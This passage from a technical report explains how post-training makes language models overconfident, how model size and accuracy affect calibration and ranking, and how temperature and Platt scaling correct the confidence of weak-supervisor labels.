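Sharpening can also leave the ranking of labels unchanged. If the reward advantage is proportional to the base model's log-odds, training multiplies all the log-odds by the same number, and a developer can undo this with a single temperature. The ranking gets worse when rewards vary for reasons unrelated to correctness. For example, suppose two labels have base probabilities of 0.60 and 0.80. If the first gets a reward advantage of 1 for its style and the second gets none, then with $\beta = 0.5$ they end up at 0.92 and 0.80, and the filter ranks the worse label higher.

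Very strong sharpening can also create ties. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini's confidence was 1.0 on 45.7% of questions in MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and GPT-4o's was 1.0 on 22.7%. A developer who wanted only the most confident 30% of GPT-4o Mini's labels could not use confidence to select them, because more than 30% are tied at 1.0.

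Even a reward model that matches human preferences exactly can cause overconfidence, because training combines the reward model's preferences with the base model's. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that with $\beta = 1$, the trained model reproduces the reward model's preferences only if the base model gives the responses equal probability. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses and the base model also gives it a probability of 0.70, the trained model gives it 0.84. The paper calls the extreme case, where the trained model almost never produces the less popular response, *preference collapse*.

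### Other causes of overconfidence

The KL formula explains inflated token probabilities, but verbalized confidence has a more direct explanation, which is that reward models score confident wording higher. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical responses and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had rejected the response. Leng and colleagues also compared two models before and after preference training. On commonsense questions, the models stated a range of confidence values before the training and mostly values near the top of the scale after it.

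Training on correctness alone creates a similar incentive. A lucky guess is rewarded as much as a known answer, and a wrong answer is penalized no more than declining to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that most benchmarks score answers the same way. It also cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user. A developer who asks a chat model to check its own labels should therefore try presenting them as someone else's.

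### Base models and their post-trained versions

The best-known early evidence is a pair of calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. The plots cover the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so these figures aren't directly comparable with a top-label ECE.

A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found that models trained with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated, but that dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. The same temperature worked for all three, which suggests that training had scaled up the logits fairly evenly. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

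Recent comparisons have found much larger effects. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on the harder MMLU-Pro. ECE was 0.02 to 0.07 for the base models and 0.33 to 0.66 for the tuned ones. Four of the pairs were:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
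| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase in ECE came from higher confidence. Fewer than half of the tuned Gemma-3-27B's answers were right, and if the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 0.96.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a smaller average effect across six pairs. Instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. Putting the question in the model's chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

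These comparisons can't show which training stage worsened calibration, because released "instruct" models have often had both supervised and preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the two stages by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only supervised instruction tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. This fits the theory, since supervised tuning uses cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule.

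Post-training doesn't always have this effect. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found that, after fine-tuning, their calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at similar confidence. High accuracy probably helped, as it did for the larger models in Shen's tests.

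Models are also more sensitive to a question's wording after post-training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. When both versions are available, the base model is the safer source of token probabilities, provided it can follow the labelling format from a few examples.

### Training methods that protect calibration

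If only a chat model is available, further training can restore some of its calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four preference-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using ordinary cross-entropy on the correct letter. On new questions from the same datasets, ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.060–0.113. On science questions from another dataset, though, temperature scaling was slightly better for two of the four models. Xiao and colleagues deliberately picked poorly calibrated models, and noted that the official Llama-3.1-8B had decent calibration in their tests.

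This method is much like the fine-tuning a weak supervisor gets anyway, yet the Llama model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on science questions was still badly overconfident. The difference in results may come from the amount of data, the learning rate or the models' starting points. Fine-tuning a chat model on trusted labels therefore doesn't guarantee that its calibration will recover.

In a second version, Xiao and colleagues also trained the models on the text of the questions. This raised the Llama-based model's accuracy from 62% to 83%, but it also raised its ECE from 0.024 to 0.090. They argue that perfect calibration is impossible above some level of accuracy. That can't be true of top-label ECE in general. A supervisor that assigns the same confidence to every label, such as 0.70, has an ECE of zero if that confidence equals its accuracy, and this holds at any accuracy. The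 trade-off more likely comes from this way of training.

#### Changing the reward

Leng and colleagues changed the reward instead. In one method, they fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on responses that people had chosen and low stated confidence on responses that people had rejected. On grade-school maths problems, this cut Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF and raised its accuracy by 2.7. Their other method leaves the reward model alone. It scores the response without its confidence statement, giving $\hat r$, compares that with a running average $\bar r$, and adjusts for the stated confidence $s$:

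$$\text{reward} = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Stating a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.5 adds 0.4 to the reward if the response scores 0.5 above average, and subtracts 0.4 if it scores 0.5 below. Both methods lowered ECE and raised AUROC compared with ordinary RLHF, and neither needs trusted answers. But the formula is linear in $s$, so whenever a response's expected score is above average, stating complete certainty maximizes the expected reward, however small the margin.

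A proper scoring rule avoids that problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence $q$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right].$$

This is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. So the best confidence to state for any given answer is the true probability that it is right, and the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. Log loss doesn't work in place of the squared error because it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. With $q = p$, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with stated confidence 0 would get 0.

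Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets:

| Training and confidence score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model), stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
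| Correctness reward, answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness and Brier reward, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was nearly the same with either reward (63.0% and 62.1%). The new reward made stated confidence far better calibrated, but the token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better. The new reward would therefore not have helped a developer who only wanted to filter labels on that task. On the other datasets, the new reward gave the best ranking and the lowest ECE.

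The method also needs thousands of trusted answers, which a developer who relies on weak labels rarely has. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) avoids this requirement by using the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy. Other methods, such as the one in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), use the base model to calibrate its post-trained version.

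### Reward models as labellers

When the weak labels are preferences, the supervisor may be a reward model, whose confidence is the sigmoid of the difference between two responses' scores. The KL formula doesn't describe how this confidence forms, because the reward model is trained with cross-entropy on people's choices. It can still become overconfident because its logits grow during training, as they do in other fine-tuned classifiers. A chat model that picks the better response by outputting its letter is different, because preference training has already changed its token probabilities.

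Disagreement among annotators limits how confident a calibrated reward model can be. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. If a share $s$ of annotators prefers the first response, two random annotators agree with probability $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, which is 0.68 when opinion splits 80 to 20. If annotators split 80 to 20 on every pair of responses, a perfect model of them would match a random annotator's choice 80% of the time. If they were instead unanimous on some pairs of responses and evenly divided on the rest, the model would match 68% of the time. An average confidence of 0.95 would be too high in either case.

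What counts as calibrated also depends on how the developer builds the checked sample. If 80% of annotators prefer one response in a pair, the correct confidence in that response is 0.80 when the trusted answer comes from one annotator, but 0.94 when it is the majority vote of five. Low confidence may therefore mean that people disagree, not that the supervisor is likely to be wrong. Dropping low-confidence pairs from preference training, or giving them less weight, then removes contested questions from the student's data or reduces their influence.

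*Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language-model judges to predict the share of annotators who prefer each response. It uses either ten annotations for each of 5,000 prompts or one annotation for each of 50,000. One annotation per prompt can be enough because a proper scoring rule gives the best average score when the judge predicts the true share. But the annotations came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the results don't show how well the method captures disagreement among people.

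The order of the responses can also distort the measurement, because preference datasets often list the preferred response first. Suppose a calibrated reward model gives the first response a probability of 0.80 in 80 pairs and 0.20 in the other 20, and the first response is preferred in all 100. The ECE computed from the first response's probability is 0.32, even though the model is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.80. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by also including every pair in reverse order, which brings the ECE here to zero. Using only the model's confidence in the response it scores higher has the same effect.

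Published measurements of reward models' calibration vary widely. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.267 and 69.6% accuracy for a Qwen-2.5-32B baseline. Two models of the same size that predict a probability for each quality rating had ECEs of 0.106 and 0.052, with accuracies of 81.0% and 90.9%. The paper grouped ratings into bad, normal and good before computing these figures, so they measure calibration on quality levels, not on the choice between two responses. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which works with preference probabilities, treated the outputs of open reward models as potentially overconfident and recalibrated them on half of each dataset before using them.

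## Whether small models' confidence is less reliable

Much of the evidence on language models' confidence comes from models larger than a typical weak supervisor, so a developer needs to know whether it applies to small ones. Size has no single effect on calibration. In research from 2017, larger image classifiers were more overconfident, but in research from 2022, larger language models were better calibrated. Differences in training explain part of this apparent conflict, and differences in accuracy explain much of the rest. In the few chat models below two billion parameters that researchers have tested, confidence was mostly poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, though there are exceptions.

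### Results on size before 2025

Guo and colleagues saw overconfidence in larger image networks, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found less of it in the newer models it covered. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences between those models, and the paper concluded that architecture was a major factor.

Language models seemed to show the opposite trend. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) tested versions of T5, a pretrained text model, with up to 11 billion parameters and found that larger ones were usually more accurate and better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same trend on multiple-choice questions but found no obvious causal connection between accuracy and calibration.

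One explanation is that developers of language models and image classifiers decide differently when to stop training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* points out that people who pretrain language models stop before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas people who train image classifiers often continue past that point to lower the error rate. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* suggests that image networks also train on small datasets, whereas language models are not limited by data in the same way. If these explanations are right, extra size makes confidence less reliable mainly when a model can overfit its training examples. Overfitting is a risk for a fine-tuned supervisor, but much less so for a base model that is only prompted.

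The evidence on ranking is just as mixed. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Within an architecture, size often correlated strongly with ECE and AUROC, but the direction depended on the architecture. Larger DLA networks had worse ECE and better AUROC, while the reverse was true of larger XCiT networks.

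How a network was trained often mattered more than its size. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in one part of their training, and distillation improved AUROC and ECE more than any other training method they tested. Some networks that were pruned and then trained to match the original's outputs ranked their answers better than the original did. Making a model smaller therefore doesn't necessarily make its confidence less reliable.

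### How accuracy distorts the comparison

Small models are usually less accurate than large ones, and both ECE and AUROC depend on accuracy. Suppose a large and a small supervisor label the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each question is either easy or hard for a given supervisor. Each supervisor is right on 90% of its easy questions, where its confidence is 0.988, and on 50% of its hard questions, where its confidence is 0.500. They differ only in that 800 questions are easy for the large supervisor and 100 are easy for the small one.

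| | Small supervisor | Large supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, right / wrong | 90 / 10 | 720 / 80 |
| Hard questions, right / wrong | 450 / 450 | 100 / 100 |
| Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| ECE | 0.009 | 0.070 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Purity of labels at 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Coverage at 0.988 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

A confidence of 0.988 is equally reliable from either supervisor, but the small one's ECE is eight times lower because it makes few confident predictions and so is rarely overconfident. Its AUROC is worse, because 450 of its 540 correct labels are lucky guesses with the same confidence as nearly all of its wrong labels. If we keep only labels with a confidence of at least 0.988, 90% of them are correct with either supervisor, but we keep eight times as many from the large one.

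The small supervisor's AUROC is in fact close to the highest possible at its accuracy. Suppose that at every confidence level a supervisor's yes-or-no labels are right at least half the time. The best case for ranking is then that each label is either certainly right or a coin flip. At accuracy $a$, a share $2a-1$ of all labels are certain and the others are coin flips. A certain label outranks every wrong one, and a lucky guess ties with every wrong one, so

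$$\text{highest AUROC} = \frac{2a-1}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a} = 1.5 - \frac{0.5}{a}$$

This ceiling on AUROC is 0.574 at 54% accuracy, 0.83 at 75% and 0.94 at 90%. An AUROC of 0.57 would therefore be close to the highest possible for the small supervisor but poor for the large one, whose ceiling is 0.89.

Galil and colleagues argue that AUROC effectively controls for differences in accuracy between models. That is reasonable for ImageNet, where random guessing is right one time in a thousand, but not for a supervisor whose accuracy on yes-or-no questions is close to chance.

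The distortion can raise or lower a small model's ECE. Among models that are nearly certain of every label, the less accurate ones have a higher ECE, even if they all assign confidence the same way. Question difficulty can add to this. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that commercial models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. The same questions are usually harder for a small model, which may make it more overconfident than a large one.

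Different measures can also favour different models on real tasks. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compared models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, the 7-billion model's ECE was 88% lower than the 70-billion model's, but its Brier score was 29% worse. When they detected paraphrases, the 7-billion model's ECE was 180% higher, but both values were small, at about 0.014 and 0.005. With a few hundred checked labels, chance alone would produce larger differences.

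### Prompted base models

Small base models can be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on open-ended trivia and mathematics questions. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the share of samples in the largest group as confidence. When base models answered without written reasoning, their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. This doesn't contradict Kadavath and colleagues' finding that calibration improved with size, because they measured a different score, the probability of an answer letter.

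Differences in accuracy don't explain every effect of model size on that kind of score. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) includes a language-understanding task on which every model did only slightly better than random choice. ECE still fell steadily as the models got larger, because the larger ones gave their answers lower confidence.

A small model can be better calibrated than a larger one from a different family. *LitCab* (2023) found that GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than LLaMA-30B even though it was less accurate. Within a family, larger models were better calibrated on short answers, but not always on long ones.

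A low ECE doesn't make a small base model useful as a labeller. In the previous section's table, the base version of Gemma-3-1B was fairly well calibrated on MMLU-Pro, but it was only about as accurate as random guessing among ten options.

There is much less evidence on whether small base models rank their answers well. Tao and colleagues tested five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose with size from 28% to 59%, but the AUROC of the token score stayed between 0.56 and 0.60, with no clear trend. That score also covers the model's explanation, so these results don't show how well the probability of a direct answer would rank the same labels.

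### Fine-tuned classifiers

The most relevant size comparison for a supervisor with a classification head is *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), which fine-tuned the standard and large versions of five pretrained models, all with well under two billion parameters. The large versions tended to have a slightly higher ECE on new examples from the training dataset, but had a lower one on data from other sources. The exception was commonsense reasoning, where the large versions were much better calibrated even on new examples from the training dataset.

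A small fine-tuned supervisor may therefore be about as well calibrated as a larger one if the unlabelled data resemble its trusted examples, but it is more likely than the larger one to be overconfident if they don't. Larger models may be better calibrated on unfamiliar data partly because they are more accurate, since calibration error and prediction error rose together on that data. The number of trusted examples may also matter more than model size within this range. The 8-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on 580 Winogrande examples was worse calibrated than Desai and Durrett's much smaller BERT and RoBERTa models were on any of their tests.

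Recent comparisons of model sizes have mostly used prompted models, so it is still unclear how size affects ranking in fine-tuned language classifiers. The ImageNet results suggest that the effect may differ between architectures, and a developer shouldn't expect a supervisor to rank labels well just because a larger model from the same family does.

### Post-trained chat models

Larger chat models generally have a lower ECE. Shen attributed this to higher accuracy, not greater doubt, and Tao and colleagues' results for post-trained Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro fit that explanation. Without the models' extended reasoning mode, the results were:

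| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE, verbalized | AUROC, verbalized | ECE, token | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.526 | 0.579 | 0.570 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.584 | 0.539 | 0.616 |
| 4 billion | 0.529 | 0.370 | 0.691 | 0.418 | 0.654 |
| 8 billion | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.712 | 0.363 | 0.572 |
| 14 billion | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.704 | 0.292 | 0.700 |
| 32 billion | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.689 | 0.149 | 0.688 |

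If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. For verbalized confidence, this sum is between 0.90 and 0.93 for every model in the table. Average confidence therefore barely changes across the models, even though accuracy nearly triples.

Ranking improved with size, but mostly among the smallest models. The AUROC for Qwen3's verbalized confidence rose from 0.53 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.69 at 4 billion, then levelled off. Gemma 3 models improved over a wider range, from 0.51 at 1 billion to 0.72 at 27 billion. Agreement among ten sampled answers ranked Qwen3's labels better than either score in the table at most sizes, but its AUROC also rose with size, from 0.63 for the smallest model to 0.82 for the largest.

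These models were not all scored on the same questions, because Tao and colleagues excluded replies that didn't follow the required format. This removed up to 5,000 of the 12,032 questions for Qwen3-0.6B. If the model broke the format more often on hard questions, its accuracy in the table is too high, and its AUROC could be too high or too low.

Small models' confidence can sometimes rank correct answers above wrong ones much better than the table suggests. In extended reasoning mode, Qwen3-1.7B had a token AUROC of 0.786, almost the same as the 32-billion-parameter model's 0.791. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 0.713. The exclusions may matter here too, because some reasoning models ran out of space before answering, perhaps more often on difficult questions.

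#### Accuracy or size?

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, used the maximum softmax probability at the answer letter, a token score closer to what a weak supervisor would provide. They tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets with two prompts. Across the models, average AUROC correlated strongly with accuracy (0.83), but ECE did not correlate significantly with it (−0.21). They concluded that more capable models will get better at ranking their answers but not necessarily at calibration.

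Comparing two of the models partly separates the effect of accuracy from that of size. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B differ greatly in size, but they were almost equally accurate, at 58.6% and 58.3%, and their AUROCs were close, at 0.71 and 0.69. Accuracy doesn't determine AUROC either, since Yi 34B was 17 percentage points more accurate than Yi 6B but its AUROC was less than 0.01 higher. All 14 models had at least 6 billion parameters, so extending the trend to a supervisor with 1 billion would be a guess.

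Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) make the best case for small models in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. They had five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3-3B to GPT-4.1, write out answers and then judge them, using variants of P(True) and other scores. On questions from medical entrance exams, Ministral got only 19% of the answers right, but its best score had an AUROC of 0.74. GPT-4.1 got 45% right, and its best score had an AUROC of 0.67. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models can judge their own answers as reliably as large ones.

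That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Each model's reported AUROC comes from the best of nine methods, chosen using the same questions, which makes the results look better than they would on new questions. The models also come from different families, so they differ in training as well as size. With ordinary P(True) for both models, Ministral was slightly better than GPT-4.1 on the medical questions (0.65 against 0.64) and better on general-knowledge questions (0.67 against 0.62), but much worse on TruthfulQA (0.57 against 0.71). This is good evidence that a 3-billion-parameter model's confidence can be informative, but the study tested no smaller models.

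Size may also have little effect on how stable confidence is when wording changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested confidence scores under variations in language and found that stability improved only mildly with size, and often inconsistently across models and scoring methods.

### Comparing two supervisors fairly

To choose between a small and a large supervisor, a developer should have both label the same checked examples, using the same prompt and method of extracting confidence. The comparison should include unusable replies, for example by counting them as labels that any filter would discard. Leaving them out could make the weaker model look better than it is, by removing questions it would have got wrong.

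The developer should also compare calibration after correcting both models' scores, because a correction can reverse the order. Shen fitted a simple two-number correction to 200 checked questions for each model and measured ECE on the remaining questions. The results for Qwen2.5 on grade-school science questions were:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
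| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.091 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

Before correction, the smallest model's ECE was more than 20 times the largest model's. Afterwards, it was slightly lower than the largest model's. But the correction couldn't improve how well the smallest model's confidence ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, so its corrected confidence reveals little more than that any given label has about a one-in-three chance of being right. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports the Brier score and AUROC alongside ECE so that a low ECE doesn't hide poor ranking.

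The 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.492, which is no better than random ordering. Low accuracy doesn't explain this result. With four answer options, AUROC can reach about 0.92 at 66.5% accuracy, provided that the model never does worse than random guessing at any confidence level.

For filtering, the most direct way to compare supervisors is by how many labels each would provide at the required purity. In an ImageNet example from Galil and colleagues, EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer, but no confidence cut-off could raise its accuracy above 95%. The transformer exceeded 95% whenever it kept fewer than half of its predictions, so a developer who needed 95% purity would have to choose it.

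### Supervisors below two billion parameters

Until a checked sample shows otherwise, a developer can assume that a post-trained chat model of this size is overconfident and that its verbalized confidence is nearly useless for filtering labels. When labels were ranked by verbalized confidence, Shen's four smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B all separated correct labels from incorrect ones at about chance level, and Qwen3-1.7B did only slightly better. Token probabilities worked somewhat better in the two smallest Qwen3 models, but two models from one family are not enough to predict how another model will behave.

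Small size alone is not a reason to expect poor calibration in base models and fine-tuned classifiers. A base model that answers directly may be well calibrated, and a fine-tuned classifier may be about as well calibrated as a larger one on familiar data. Neither result shows whether confidence can identify the wrong labels, so the developer has to measure AUROC, and the purity of the kept labels at the intended coverage, on the supervisor that will do the labelling, with any compression already applied. Tao and colleagues found that storing models' weights at lower precision made confidence slightly worse, more noticeably in smaller models.

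It takes many checked labels to detect that a confidence score ranks labels only slightly better than chance. With 200 yes-or-no labels and an AUROC of 0.57, the 95% interval is roughly 0.49 to 0.65, which includes 0.5, the value for random ordering. A developer would need about 700 labels to have a 90% chance of distinguishing 0.57 from 0.5. The developer can also compare the AUROC with the ceiling for the supervisor's accuracy to see how much a different confidence score could help. If a supervisor is right 54% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.57, a different score could hardly rank its labels better, so the developer needs a more accurate supervisor. If it is right 80% of the time with the same AUROC, the ceiling is 0.875, and the developer might find many more of the wrong labels with a better score.

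## Recalibrating with checked labels

A developer who finds that a supervisor is overconfident can use checked labels to correct its scores. The usual approach is to fit a function that turns the supervisor's confidence into a better estimate of its accuracy, without changing the supervisor itself. The simplest function has one parameter, so a few hundred checked labels are often enough to fit it. More flexible functions can correct more kinds of error, but they need more checked labels and overfit more easily. Most of these functions keep the supervisor's labels in nearly the same order of confidence, so they help more with estimating how many labels are wrong than with finding which ones are.

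### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Check a random sample of the data that the supervisor will label, and set part of it aside for testing.
2. On the rest, find the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss.
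3. Divide the logits of all the unlabelled examples by that $T$ and apply the softmax.
4. Measure calibration on the part set aside.

For the overconfident supervisor with five confidence values, log loss is 0.626 at $T = 1$, 0.570 at $T = 1.5$, 0.572 at $T = 3$ and lowest at $T = 2$, where it is 0.561. Dividing by 2 turns logits of 3.27 and 0.50 into 1.635 and 0.25, which lowers the confidence from 0.941 to 0.80. The five confidence values become 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, which are exactly the accuracies of their groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.093 to 0. The AUROC stays at 0.69. The correction is perfect only because every logit in this example is double its calibrated value, and real logits are rarely distorted so evenly.

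A small sample also makes the fitted temperature uncertain. With 200 checked labels from this supervisor, $T$ would usually fall between about 1.5 and 3. Even at the ends of that range, the true ECE would be about 0.05 or less, roughly half its original value. A developer who can't spare labels for testing can use cross-fitting here too, correcting each fifth of the sample with a temperature fitted on the rest. The developer can then fit the final temperature on the whole sample.

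Temperature scaling works without the original logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum of these powers gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$. For probabilities of 0.941 and 0.059 and $T = 2$, the square roots are 0.970 and 0.243, which sum to 1.213, so the higher probability becomes 0.970 / 1.213 = 0.80. But if a service has rounded the probability to 1.00, no temperature can change it.

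Mattei and Loureiro also prove that the log loss has a single best temperature if the checked sample contains at least one wrong label. If every label is right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the "corrected" confidence approaches 1 for every label. A supervisor that is right 95% of the time still has about an 8% chance of getting 50 checked labels all right. One remedy they mention is to require $T \ge 1$, which stops the correction from raising confidence but also prevents it from fixing an underconfident supervisor. Another is to smooth the trusted answers slightly, so that none has a target probability of exactly 1.

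### What a temperature does to the ranking

With two classes, no temperature can change the order of the labels. The confidence depends only on the distance between the two logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|z_1 - z_2|/T}}$$

If one label has a larger distance than another at $T = 1$, it has a larger distance at every temperature. Changing the temperature therefore doesn't change the AUROC or which labels a filter keeps at a fixed coverage.

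With three or more classes, this guarantee fails. Suppose one example has logits (2, 0, 0) and another has (3, 1.9, −10):

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| (3, 1.9, −10) | 0.750 | 0.634 |

The first example starts with higher confidence than the second but ends with lower confidence, because its label has two unlikely alternatives and both gain probability as the temperature rises. In the second example, only one alternative gains much, because the third class is almost impossible at either temperature. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which the order of three images by confidence is different at each of $T = 0.3$, 1 and 3.

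The change can be large enough to matter. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that dividing the logits by about 15 lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.841 to 0.789, though most supervisors need a much smaller correction. A developer with a multiclass supervisor should therefore measure ranking before and after recalibrating, as *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) does, and can filter by the original scores if they rank better.

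*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a classifier with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. At accuracy $a$ and coverage $c$, the ideal purity is 1 if $c \le a$ and $a/c$ otherwise. The overconfident supervisor is right 70% of the time, so its ideal purity at 40% coverage is 1. Its actual purity is 0.85, and temperature scaling leaves the gap of 0.15 unchanged. In the paper's experiments on synthetic, image and language data, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. Rabanser and Papernot argue that closing the gap requires a method that uses more information about each example and can reorder the labels.

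### Platt scaling

*Platt scaling* fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes a new probability from a single logit $z$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

For a yes-or-no supervisor, $z$ can be the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. Setting $b = 0$ gives temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$. A nonzero $b$ can correct for a supervisor that favours one answer.

In the earlier example, the supervisor's "yes" labels at confidence 0.80 were right 70% of the time, and its "no" labels at the same confidence were right 90% of the time. No temperature can separate the two groups. Platt scaling with $a = 1.10$ and $b = -0.675$ gives the "yes" labels a confidence of 0.70 and the "no" labels 0.90. This also improves the ranking, because labels that were tied are now in the right order. However, the shift turns "yes" labels with an original confidence below about 0.65 into "no" labels. The developer then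 has to decide whether to train the student on the new labels and, if so, measure their accuracy again.

A developer can instead apply the formula to the score of the chosen label and fit $q$ to whether that label is right. This never changes a label, and it allows a confidence below one half. The ranking of labels by confidence stays the same as long as $a$ is positive. If the supervisor's scores barely separate right labels from wrong ones, the fitted $a$ can be negative by chance in a small sample of checked labels, which would reverse the ranking.

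### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

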